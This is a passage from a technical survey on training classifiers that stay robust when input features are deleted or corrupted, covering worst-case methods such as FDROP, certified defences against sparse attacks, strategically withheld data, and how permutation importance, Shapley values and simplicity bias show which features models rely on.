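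The difficulty is that $s_i$ is itself the result of a maximisation, which changes whenever the weights change:

$$s_i = \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_j \alpha_j\, y_i w_j x_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le \alpha_j \le 1,\ \ \sum_j \alpha_j = K.$$

Here $\alpha_j = 1$ means that the opponent deletes feature $j$. Allowing fractions makes no difference to the result, because a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner of the permitted region, and at every corner all the $\alpha_j$ are 0 or 1. Linear programming theory then supplies an equivalent minimisation, the dual problem, with the same optimal value:

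$$s_i = \min_{z,\,v}\ Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{with}\quad v_j \ge 0,\ \ z + v_j \ge y_i w_j x_{ij}.$$

The number $z$ is a threshold, and $v_j$ is the amount by which contribution $j$ exceeds it. Suppose the contributions are 5, 3 and 1 and the opponent may delete two features. A threshold of 3 gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, the sum of the two largest contributions. Thresholds of 0 and 4 both give 9, so minimizing over $z$ gives the correct value of 8.

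Training is now a minimisation inside a minimisation, and the two can be combined into a single quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Standard software can find its global optimum. The program has roughly one unknown for every feature of every example, so in 2006 it was practical for about a thousand examples with a thousand features. Listing every possible deletion would be infeasible, since there are more than $10^{79}$ ways to delete 50 pixels from a 784-pixel image.

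Developers can extend the SVM beyond linear classifiers, but Globerson and Roweis left open how to do the same for FDROP. SVM training uses the examples only through their dot products, and replacing these products with other functions produces curved boundaries. FDROP deletes features, which changes the products themselves.

FDROP's opponent can choose different features for each example, but a dead pixel is missing from every photograph. To model this, the game can require the opponent to delete the same set of $K$ features from every example. This opponent is weaker, but the optimisation is harder. A pixel that supports the correct label in one image may count against it in another. Its effect also depends on the other deletions, because an example with a margin of 5 incurs no hinge loss until several deletions have brought the margin below 1. The opponent can therefore no longer rank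 features one at a time. Globerson and Roweis know of no efficient way to find the worst set other than trying all of them, and their experiments often needed $K$ to be around ten. With 784 pixels, there are about $10^{22}$ such sets. FDROP covers this case, since its opponent can delete the same features every time, but it trains the classifier against more harm than a dead pixel can do.

### Results with random and deliberate deletion

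Globerson and Roweis first tested FDROP on artificial data with 20 features. The rule that generated the labels gave the first feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. They trained on complete data with $K = 1$, then set feature 1 to zero in a growing share of the test cases. The SVM's error rose with that share, while FDROP's stayed roughly constant.

They next used 12 pairs of MNIST digits on which an SVM made more than 5% errors, with only 50 training images per digit. They deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. FDROP's error grew more slowly than the SVM's as more pixels were deleted. FDROP's opponent also chose pixels that mattered to the digit's appearance, and removing 50 of them from a 5 left something that looked like a 3.

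Globerson and Roweis trained FDROP against worst-case deletions but tested it on random ones. The experiment shows that preparing for an opponent also helps against chance failures, at least when training data are scarce, but it doesn't show how the classifier would do against a real opponent. They also chose $K$ separately for each deletion level, using 200 held-out images with as many pixels missing as the test images. For telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, the best $K$ was about 25. This is plausible because a few well-aimed deletions can do as much harm as many random ones. But a developer can tune $K$ this way only by knowing roughly how many pixels will fail, so the method requires more information in practice than in theory.

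The spam tests used a public collection described by 57 terms and a researcher's mailbox described by 185 terms, again with 50 training messages. On the public collection, FDROP beat the SVM even when no terms were missing. Globerson and Roweis suggest that this happened because the mail was changing over time or because the SVM had overfitted. On the private mailbox, FDROP's advantage disappeared once more than 20 terms were deleted, when both classifiers made about as many errors as a program that labels every message legitimate.

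Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, modified the game between the classifier and its opponent in two ways. They assign each feature $j$ a value $v_j$ and let the opponent delete any set with a total value of at most $N$, so deleting an informative pixel uses up more of this limit than deleting a corner pixel. They also cap the size of each weight, whereas FDROP penalises the sum of squared weights, to keep the classifier from relying on a few strong features.

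In the version by Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, training minimises the average of the penalties $\xi_i \ge 0$, subject to $|w_j| \le C$ and

$$y_i\Big(b + \sum_{j \in J} w_j x_{ij}\Big) \ \ge\ \frac{V(J)}{P} - \xi_i$$

for every example $i$ and every set $J$ of features that the opponent could leave intact. Here $b$ is a constant, $V(J)$ is the total value of the remaining features, and $P$ is the total value of all features minus $N$. The required margin is 1 when the opponent has used the whole budget, and larger when more features remain. All the conditions are linear, but their number grows exponentially with the number of features. Duality again shrinks the problem, this time to a linear program whose size is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. The smaller program is exact if every $v_j$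 is 0 or 1, and otherwise an approximation with a bounded error.

The linear program needs a lot of memory (16 GB for MNIST), so the researchers also offer an online method based on the Perceptron, an early algorithm that processes one example at a time. For each example, the opponent deletes the most harmful permitted set of features. If the margin is then too small, the algorithm moves the weights of the features that are left towards the correct answer and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier uses the weights averaged over all steps.

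Dekel and Shamir illustrate the benefit with 20 ordinary features, which together can predict the label at most 80% of the time, and two more features that are exact copies of the label. With one copy deleted, an SVM and the linear program both made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error rose to 47.7%, close to guessing, while the linear program's was 22%. The result depends on prior knowledge, because the researchers had given each copy a value of 10 and every other feature a value of 1, and had set $N$ to 20, exactly enough to delete both copies.

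On real data, they first repeated the random-deletion tests on spam and on the digits 4 and 7, where the linear program did clearly better than both FDROP and the SVM. They say they deleted only non-zero features. Most of an MNIST image is black background, so 150 deletions, though only 19% of all pixels, remove a much larger share of the non-zero ones.

Dekel and colleagues then tested against a simulated opponent that deleted the features that contributed most to the correct answer relative to their value. Both of their methods and FDROP beat the SVM on all four datasets. The three robust methods were about equal on breast-cancer data with 10 features and spam data with 57. The new methods beat FDROP on two handwritten-digit datasets, with 256 and 784 pixels. The researchers attribute this to neighbouring pixels carrying much the same information, which lets a classifier use the remaining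 pixels when some are deleted.

These digit results depend on the feature values, which Dekel and colleagues calculated from how informative each pixel is about the label. When they gave every pixel the same value, even a small budget let the opponent ruin every classifier they tried, including their own. Worst-case training cannot compensate for losing evidence that has no substitute. The researchers suggest that a designer could justify giving important pixels higher values by fitting more reliable sensors for them.

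### The three-feature example again

Suppose an opponent can set one feature per input to zero in the earlier example, where the features match the label with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. With equal weights, the prediction is still correct when all three features match, which happens 57.6% of the time. When exactly two match (35.2%), the opponent deletes one of them, and the resulting tie gives the right answer half the time. The accuracy is therefore 57.6 + 17.6 = 75.2%.

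With weights (3,1,1), the opponent deletes feature 1 whenever it matches, and features 2 and 3 then give the right answer 80% of the time. When feature 1 does not match, the prediction is wrong without any deletion. Feature 1 matches 90% of the time, so the accuracy is 0.9 × 80% = 72%.

The log-odds weights (2.20, 1.39, 1.39) also score 72%, although they give the best possible prediction for every missingness pattern when features disappear at random. They do worse than equal weights on the 6.4% of inputs where feature 1 is wrong and the other two are right. On those inputs the opponent deletes feature 2 or 3, which produces a tie under equal weights but an error under the log-odds weights, because they give feature 1 more weight. When the deleted feature is chosen at random instead, the log-odds weights score 86.7% and equal weights 83.3%. So the missing-data view and the worst-case view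 lead to different classifiers even in this small problem, where everything about the features is known.

### Guarantees for any replacement value

FDROP's protection assumes that a deleted feature becomes zero. A sensor stuck at another value can do more harm. For example, the classifier with weights (3,1,1) fell to 50% accuracy when feature 1 was fixed at +1. Research on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to cause an error, offers guarantees without this assumption. A certificate against sparse attacks proves that the prediction for a given input stays the same whatever values an attacker writes into any $\rho$ of its features. It therefore also covers deletion, whether a feature is replaced with zero, its mean or a stuck reading.

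Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain such certificates by voting. They keep $k$ randomly chosen pixels of an image, blank out the rest, and classify the result with a network trained on images ablated the same way. They repeat this 10,000 times and predict the class with the most votes.

Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ of the $d$ pixels. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ ways to choose the $k$ pixels to keep, and $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of them avoid every changed pixel. A random subset therefore includes at least one changed pixel with probability

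$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}.$$

Subsets that avoid the changed pixels produce the same votes as before, so the attack can shift a class's share of the vote by at most $\Delta$. A class with a share above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ is certain to keep its majority.

For MNIST, with $d = 784$ and $k = 45$, eight changed pixels give $\Delta \approx 0.38$, so a prediction is safe if it wins more than 88% of the vote. With $k = 100$, $\Delta$ would be about 0.67, and not even a unanimous vote would be enough. Keeping fewer pixels strengthens the guarantee but gives the network less information. Because the vote shares are estimated from a sample, Levine and Feizi state their guarantees with 95% confidence.

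The loss in clean accuracy varied widely across datasets. With $k = 45$, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against any change to eight pixels, with 96.7% accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, they certified half the images against any change to seven pixels, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 78.3%. On ImageNet, they certified half the images against any change to 16 pixels, and accuracy fell from about 76% to 61%.

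The way they blank out pixels also affects the result. They encode a brightness $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and a blank as $(0,0)$, which no shade of grey can produce. Replacing blanks with the average grey lowered the typical MNIST guarantee only from eight pixels to seven. That grey is rare in the images, so it still marks most blanks, much as a constant fill value can in the missing-data theorems. A rival method by Lee and colleagues filled the blanks with random values, which hides their location, and its typical guarantee was four pixels.

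Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, propose feature partition aggregation, a method that does not use random sampling. It divides the features into non-overlapping groups, trains a separate model on each group, and combines their predictions by voting. A changed feature can then affect only one vote.

Suppose 25 models vote 18 to 7. Each flipped vote takes one from the winner and gives one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. After five flips the count is 13 to 12, and a sixth reverses the result, so changes to any five features cannot reverse the prediction. If a flag marks the missing features, the affected models can abstain. An abstention shrinks the lead by only one, so the winner still leads 8 to 7 after ten abstentions. In this scheme, an unflagged fault can shrink the lead twice as much as a flagged one. If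 one faulty station supplies ten columns and all ten belong to the same model, the fault affects only one vote.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with an improved version of randomized ablation on two image collections and two tabular tasks. The "features covered" columns give the largest number of changed features for which each method could protect at least half of the test cases.

| Task | Total features | Features covered by partition | Accuracy | Features covered by ablation | Accuracy |
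|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 13 | 62.4% | 10 | 64.7% |
| MNIST | 784 | 12 | 87.2% | 10 | 93.1% |
| Temperature, to within 3 °C | 128 | 4 | 76.1% | 1 | 75.2% |
| House price, to within 15% | 352 | 3 | 65.5% | 1 | 67.2% |

When Hammoudeh and Lowd tuned their method to cover only as many features as ablation did, it was 3 to 17 percentage points more accurate across all four tasks and hundreds to thousands of times faster. Its guarantees are certain rather than statistical. They also cover features that an attacker corrupted in the training data, which matters when the same party supplies a column both before and after deployment. The main drawback is that no model can use interactions between features in different groups.

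Both methods certify robustness only to small losses, about 1% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 and 3% of the columns in the temperature data. Experiments with random deletion often remove a tenth or a half of the features. A certificate is a lower bound, so the real tolerance can be much higher. When Levine and Feizi attacked their MNIST classifier, the attack typically had to change 31 pixels to succeed, while the certificate covered only eight.

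Some later work still votes over random subsets. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, describe this method as the basis of state-of-the-art certified defences and of some protections for large language models against harmful prompts, where a mask symbol replaces each deleted word. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the input. Other researchers have moved away from voting. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) presents a classifier with deterministic certificates that beat randomized ablation's for most numbers of changed pixels on MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) is closer to FDROP. It trains neural networks directly on attacked images and reports 61–66% accuracy under a strong attack at a sparsity level of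 20, but does not prove that a better attack would fail.

### The charge of pessimism

*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) objects that worst-case methods minimise the loss in a scenario that is very unlikely in practice, and proposes minimising the average loss under random corruption instead. The objection is strong for a camera with dying pixels, because hardware faults occur regardless of which pixel is most informative in each photograph. Dropout, which zeroes random features during training, is an average-case rival to FDROP, although *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves that it also solves a game against an opponent who chooses the distribution of the noise.

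Dekel and colleagues reply that a classifier that can withstand an opponent will certainly handle less deliberate losses. Accidental losses within the same budget can't do more harm than the opponent's, but the log-odds weights show that the classifier may not be the best one for accidental losses. In the experiments with random deletion, worst-case training outperformed an SVM that had not been prepared for missing features. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on randomly deleted features.

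*Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (Liu, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) measures how much accuracy is lost in ordinary cases by guarding against extreme ones. It studies a related problem, predicting a number when the developer knows which feature will be missing. The usual predictor minimises the average squared error given the remaining features, which for linear models amounts to imputing the missing feature by regression. Its errors can be very large when the missing value is extreme. A "conservative" predictor accepts a larger average error to keep its errors uncorrelated with the missing feature. In simulations with 1,000 training examples, it cut the squared error in extreme cases by 87% but doubled it in ordinary ones.

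They use the remaining features to estimate how likely the missing value is to be extreme, and weight the two predictors accordingly. This adaptive predictor cut the error in extreme cases by 71% and raised it in ordinary ones by 30%. The changes were smaller on real data. In predicting daily nitrogen-oxide pollution from the previous 28 days, without that day's ozone reading, the conservative predictor reduced the error in extreme cases by 24.7% and raised it otherwise by 3.5%. The adaptive one reduced it by 11.4% in extreme cases and raised it otherwise by 0.4%. Some protection against extreme cases can therefore add little error in ordinary ones, provided that the observed features help predict when the missing value is extreme.

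The objection is much weaker where people decide what to withhold. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of American college applicants who take both standard admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, and report only the better score. The college cannot tell them apart from applicants who took one test. If it accepts everyone with a high ACT score and no SAT score, it also has to accept everyone with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they can hide the low one. The missingness pattern therefore depends on the classifier, so no pattern observed before deployment is a reliable guide. If every applicant in the training data had reported both scores, the college could reject anyone with a missing score. The difficulty arises because some applicants took only one test.

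A classifier is called "truthful" if withholding a feature never improves an applicant's result. One way to build one is a version of logistic regression in which all features and weights are non-negative and a missing feature counts as zero, so hiding a feature can never raise the score. Another, called hill-climbing, trains several classifiers that each require a particular set of features and reject applicants who lack any of them. An applicant succeeds if at least one classifier accepts them, so withholding a feature can only reduce the number of classifiers that might do so.

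Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these methods on credit data from four countries. The data had four features, 20% of values missing at random, and equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. The table compares hill-climbing with reduced models and with imputation by the mean or the most common value, all based on logistic regression.

| Credit data | Reduced models, honest | Reduced models, withholding | Imputation, honest | Imputation, withholding | Hill-climbing, either way |
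|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8% | 54.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 79.2% |
| Germany | 63.1% | 50.8% | 66.3% | 58.0% | 63.9% |
| Poland | 67.0% | 51.1% | 71.4% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Taiwan | 66.5% | 59.0% | 67.0% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

Reduced models, which performed best in Saar-Tsechansky and Provost's experiments, performed worst here. They apply a separate rule to each combination of reported features, so an applicant has many chances to find a lenient one. Imputation worked when the filled-in values hurt the applicant, as in the Australian data, and failed when they helped. With all the available features instead of four, imputation fell to 50–52% on three of the four datasets. When everyone was honest, hill-climbing scored 0.4 to 5.5 points lower than imputation. It can also hurt people who have innocent reasons for missing information, such as immigrants without a credit history.

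These applicants want to be approved, whether or not they deserve it, while FDROP's opponent deletes features to cause errors. A good borrower who hides a feature to get a loan causes no error. Similarly, spammers can drop words from spam but not from other people's legitimate mail, whereas FDROP's opponent deletes features from both. A model of the opponent's actual aims can therefore be less pessimistic than FDROP without assuming that deletions are random.

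Keeping the classifier secret is not a dependable alternative. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, 2025) models people who can't see the current classifier, so they manipulate their features in response to a weighted average of past ones. In this model, secrecy can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that grows with how long people remember past classifiers or with how many profiles can pass for the same one.

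Robust training also cannot stop spammers permanently. Dekel and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how much an opponent can corrupt, but real spammers can keep spoiling one feature after another. Eventually the filter's owner has to design new features and retrain. A robust filter spreads its weights over many features, so it lasts longer and gives its owner more time to respond.

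## The view that accuracy loss shows which inputs a model relies on

To test whether a spam filter spreads its weights over many words or depends on a few, its owner can delete one word from every test message, measure the accuracy again, and repeat this for the next word. Designers of robust classifiers treat the drop in accuracy as damage to prevent, while interpretability researchers treat it as a measure of reliance, meaning how far this particular model's predictions depend on the deleted feature.

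The main argument for such a test is that it intervenes on the model itself. A correlation between a column and the label describes the data, but the model may not use that column. A model's weights can also mislead. In the three-feature example, the classifier with weights (3,1,1) gives features 2 and 3 positive weights, but they can never outweigh feature 1, so setting either of them to zero changes no prediction. A deletion test reveals this. It also needs only inputs and outputs, so outsiders can run it on a commercial model whose workings are secret if they can query it. The result is measured in percentage points of accuracy, which mean the same for a decision tree as for a neural network.

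### Permutation importance and model reliance

The tester still has to choose a replacement value. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman took the replacements from the data. A random forest classifies by a vote among many decision trees, each fitted to a random sample of the training data. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one column's values among the examples left out of that tree's sample, then used the tree to classify those examples again. The column's permutation importance is the resulting percentage increase in the forest's error rate. Shuffling preserves the column's mean and spread but breaks its link with the label. It can also pair values that never occur together in reality.

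Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extend the idea to any fixed model $f$. Let $X_1$ be the feature under test, $X_2$ all the others, and $L$ the loss, which for a classifier can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Draw two examples, $a$ and $b$, independently, and give example $b$ the value of $X_1$ from example $a$. The model reliance of $f$ on $X_1$ is

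$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f, (Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f, (Y, X_1, X_2)\big)}.$$

A value of 1 means that scrambling the feature doesn't change the error, and 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$ works equally well and measures the accuracy lost. Breiman used one random shuffle, but Fisher and colleagues average over all $n(n-1)$ pairs of different examples, so their result doesn't depend on a particular shuffle.

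In the three-feature example, scrambling a feature makes it +1 or −1 with equal probability. When the weights are equal, a scrambled feature 1 only breaks ties between the other two features. Accuracy falls from 92.8% to 80%, the same as when feature 1 is set to zero. The table gives the other cases.

| | Equal weights, feature 1 | Equal weights, feature 2 or 3 | (3,1,1), feature 1 | (3,1,1), feature 2 or 3 |
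|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reliance | 2.8 | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Points lost when scrambled | 12.8 | 7.8 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Points lost when set to zero | 12.8 | 7.8 | 10.0 | 0 |

For the classifier with weights (3,1,1), scrambling feature 1 reduces accuracy four times as much as zeroing it. When feature 1 is zero, features 2 and 3 determine the prediction, but a scrambled value still outweighs them and is wrong half the time.

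Reliance measured by scrambling is therefore not the same as robustness to a missing value. The classifier with log-odds weights (2.20, 1.39, 1.39) shows this even more clearly. It makes the same prediction as the equal-weight classifier on every complete input, and scrambling produces only complete inputs, so the two classifiers have identical model reliance on every feature. But the log-odds classifier loses less accuracy when feature 2 is missing.

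Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when a prediction flips. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, the documentation for a commercial random-forest program, Breiman and Adele Cutler later dropped the error rate because it was too volatile when there were many columns. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

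### Needed features and sufficient features

Breiman noticed that a feature with a high importance score doesn't necessarily add much to the others. In a diabetes dataset, variable 2 had by far the highest score when the variables were shuffled, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest fitted to all the variables had an error of 23.1%, and one fitted to variable 2 alone had 29.7%. Adding variable 6 to variable 2 reduced the error to 26.4%, but adding variable 8 instead reduced it only to 29.4%, even though variable 8 had scored higher than variable 6. Variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2, so it adds almost nothing to a forest that already has variable 2. It still scored highly because the full forest used both variables, and shuffling either one raised the error.

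In another dataset, the task was to classify members of Congress as Republican or Democratic from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error, and a forest fitted to that vote alone had an error rate of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. So the full forest depended on this vote, and the vote was also enough by itself. Neither property implies the other, because a model may not use a feature that would be enough alone, and may depend on one that would be of little use alone.

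Developers can estimate how necessary a feature is by comparing the full model with one retrained without it, and how sufficient it is by comparing the full model with one trained on that feature alone. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance because it compares two models made by the same training procedure and doesn't describe either one. In the three-feature example, scrambling feature 2 lowers the equal-weight classifier's accuracy by 7.8 points. A classifier retrained without feature 2 is still right 90% of the time, only 2.8 points below the best possible accuracy, so the equal-weight classifier relies on feature 2 more than the task requires.

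Even retraining tests only the models that one training procedure produces. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a chosen class whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. The lowest and highest model reliance on a feature across this set form a range called model class reliance. If the upper end is low, developers can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, but if the lower end is high, every model in the set relies heavily on it.

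Suppose a developer accepts any classifier with an error of at most 10% in the three-feature example. Both sets of weights qualify, so reliance on feature 1 ranges at least from 2.8 to 5.0. It cannot fall below 2, because no rule has an error below 20% once feature 1 is scrambled. Reliance on feature 2 can be as low as 1, since a classifier with weights (3,1,1) does not use it. A developer who expects sensor 2 to fail could choose those weights and lose 2.8 points of clean accuracy, but every acceptable classifier relies on sensor 1.

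Researchers can also use this range to study a proprietary model they cannot inspect, such as COMPAS, which scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Fisher and colleagues fitted flexible models to predict people's COMPAS scores from public criminal records, then computed how much the well-performing ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their well-performing models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

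### Redundant features

Testing features one at a time can badly understate a model's reliance on them when several carry the same signal. Suppose columns A and B are both copies of the label, coded as +1 or −1, and a classifier adds them up. Setting either column to zero leaves accuracy at 100%, but setting both to zero lowers it to 50%.

Scrambling does better here because a scrambled A contradicts B half the time, and the resulting ties lower accuracy to 75%. With three copies, scrambling also fails, because the two intact copies always outvote the scrambled one. Retraining fails even with two copies, because a model trained without A uses B instead.

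The simplest remedy is group deletion, which removes related features together. In Fisher and colleagues' definition, $X_1$ can hold several columns, such as all the readings from one station, and testers can also group columns that predict each other. But testers have to know which columns belong together, because there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version of reliance, which scrambles a feature only among examples that have the same values for all the others, so it measures only the information that no other feature supplies. For the weights (3,1,1), reliance on feature 1 falls from 5.0 to 2.9 because features 2 and 3 partly predict it. When two features are exact copies, the conditional loss for each is zero by design, even though losing both would severely reduce accuracy. Conditional reliance is also hard to estimate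 when the other features are numerous or continuous, since few examples match. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others and scrambling only the prediction errors, which assumes that these errors are independent of the other features.

Shapley averaging, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, avoids choosing the groups. It starts with every feature deleted and restores them one by one in some order. Each feature gets credit for the accuracy gained when it returns, averaged over all possible orders:

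$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[a(S \cup \{j\}) - a(S)\big],$$

where $a(S)$ is the model's accuracy when only the features in $S$ are intact. With two copies, whichever comes first raises accuracy from 50% to 100% and the other adds nothing, so each gets 25 points. The credits always add up to the total gain over having no features.

For the classifier with weights (3,1,1) and zeros as replacements, feature 1 gets 20 points of credit and features 2 and 3 get 10 each. Zeroing one feature at a time gave losses of 10, 0 and 0. Features 2 and 3 never affect a prediction while feature 1 is present, so their credit reflects only their value as backups. That is useful for planning for failures but misleading for someone who wants to know what the model does with complete inputs. The average also depends heavily on accuracy with most features deleted, where the replacement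 value matters most. There are $2^d$ subsets, so in practice users sample some of the orders. SHAP, a popular tool, applies the same averaging to a single prediction instead of to accuracy.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks often do not use features that could serve as a backup. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly but some are harder to use. A single threshold separates the classes along the simplest feature. Along a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs several boundaries to separate them. Shah and colleagues trained networks on one simple feature and many 5-slab ones, then replaced either the simple feature or all the others with random draws from their usual values, which is the same as scrambling.

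Randomising the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Randomising all the harder features together did not change the predictions and had no visible effect on the scores behind them. This held for three types of network, and one type still relied only on the simple feature when there were 249 harder ones. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the harder features. For a simplified version of the data, Shah and colleagues prove that the weights a network with one hidden layer learns for the simple feature are about $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than those for the harder one, where $d$ is the number of features.

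They found the same with images. Each picture joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Replacing the photographs had no effect, and replacing the digits left the output scores unrelated to the class. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. So when the digits become useless, such a network loses roughly 50 points of accuracy, less than 5 of them because of the lost information and nearly all the rest because it doesn't use the photographs.

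Networks can rely on a simple feature even when harder features are more accurate. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature 95% predictive and the harder features fully predictive. Networks trained on the harder features alone reached 100% accuracy, but networks trained on all the features stayed at about 95% and fell to chance when the simple feature was randomised. An extensive search over training settings didn't help. Combining several networks or training them on adversarial examples also didn't make them use the harder features.

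This evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use such datasets because features in natural images have no general definition. These datasets are also extreme cases, because one easy feature is enough, or nearly enough, to predict the class. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real images of textures. ResNet-50 used a few low-frequency components, which carry broad variations in brightness, even though the many high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, predicted the class better.

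### Why training concentrates reliance

One explanation is that a network learns little more once a simple feature works. Training changes a network's weights in proportion to how much the change would reduce its errors. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these changes become very small for examples the network already classifies well. If the network can identify every cow in the training photographs by the grass, further training does little to teach it what a cow looks like.

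The same work tests a remedy on the digit-and-photograph data. The remedy is to train a network, find the strongest directions in each of its weight matrices, and train a new network that cannot use those directions. After several rounds, the networks do learn from the photographs. The method fails on larger image networks, where a related technique that rewards diversity works better.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the concentration as a trade-off between a rule's complexity and its accuracy. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. With $N$ training examples, a rule $p$ has the total cost

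$$\underbrace{L(p)}_{\text{bits to describe the rule}} + \; N \cdot \underbrace{D(p)}_{\text{extra bits per example}},$$

where $D(p)$ measures how far the rule's probabilities are from the true ones. Suppose a rule based on colour costs 100 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per example, while a rule based on shape costs 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 2,500 examples, and shape is cheaper after that.

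To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digits' colour was an easier but less reliable clue than their shape, and in some experiments a watermark was a harder but more accurate one. They used permutation importance to find the amount of data at which the networks switched from relying mainly on one feature to relying mainly on another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. As the theory predicts, the networks switched from colour to shape when trained on more data, and from shape to the watermark, where there was one, when trained on still more. Collecting more data can therefore make a classifier depend on a clue that is more likely to fail outside the training setting.

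The optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, also affects which inputs a model relies on. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with Muon, which is newer and faster. In simplified networks, SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at the same rate. They then added a bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that identified the digit, and tested the trained networks on images where pixel and digit disagreed. With identical training data, the SGD network mostly classified images by the digit and the Muon network mostly by the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD on digits without the pixel. Muon's more even learning therefore helps when the strongest feature is fragile, but hurts when that feature is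 the one worth learning.

*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises a rival explanation, that the bias comes from the networks' design, because even networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) partly supports this, showing that changing the activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each unit, altered how well networks learned the digit and photograph halves of combined images. But design cannot be the whole explanation, since Dragutinović and colleagues altered networks' reliance on features by changing only the optimiser. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, raises a third possibility, that networks favour the most frequent patterns in the data and simple patterns happen to be frequent.

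### Shifting a feature's average

Both deletion and scrambling destroy a feature's information completely. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, propose a gentler test, which moves a feature's average while changing the data as little as possible. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of moving one set of data points onto another, where moving a point costs the square of the distance. If $Q$ is the original dataset and $t$ the desired average of feature $j$, the altered dataset $P$ solves

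$$\min_P\ W_2^2(P, Q) \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[X_j] = t.$$

Long moves are penalized disproportionately more than short ones, so the total penalty is smallest when every point moves by the same amount, $t - m_j$, where $m_j$ is the original average and $t$ is the new one. For example, raising the average age by five years means adding five years to everyone's age. A setting $\tau$ makes features with different units comparable. At $\tau = 0$ the data are unchanged, at −1 the new average equals the feature's 5th percentile, and at 1 it equals the 95th.

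Monteiro and Loubes applied the test to Adult Income, a dataset of 48,842 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained four kinds of model and recorded the share of people predicted to be high earners as they shifted the features' averages. The share rose with average age up to about 50 and rose clearly with years of education. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, capital gains had the most influence. Shifting either age or education changed up to nearly 10% of individual predictions. Raising the average capital gain also narrowed the gap between the rates of high-income predictions for women and men, so an unfair model could look fairer on a suitably shifted sample.

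For images, they shifted the average brightness by adding the same amount to every pixel. They tested a network with 91% accuracy on unaltered images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Full brightening changed almost 20% of its predictions, while darkening changed few. The network predicted "sandal" and "sneaker" less often and "ankle boot" more often for brighter pictures.

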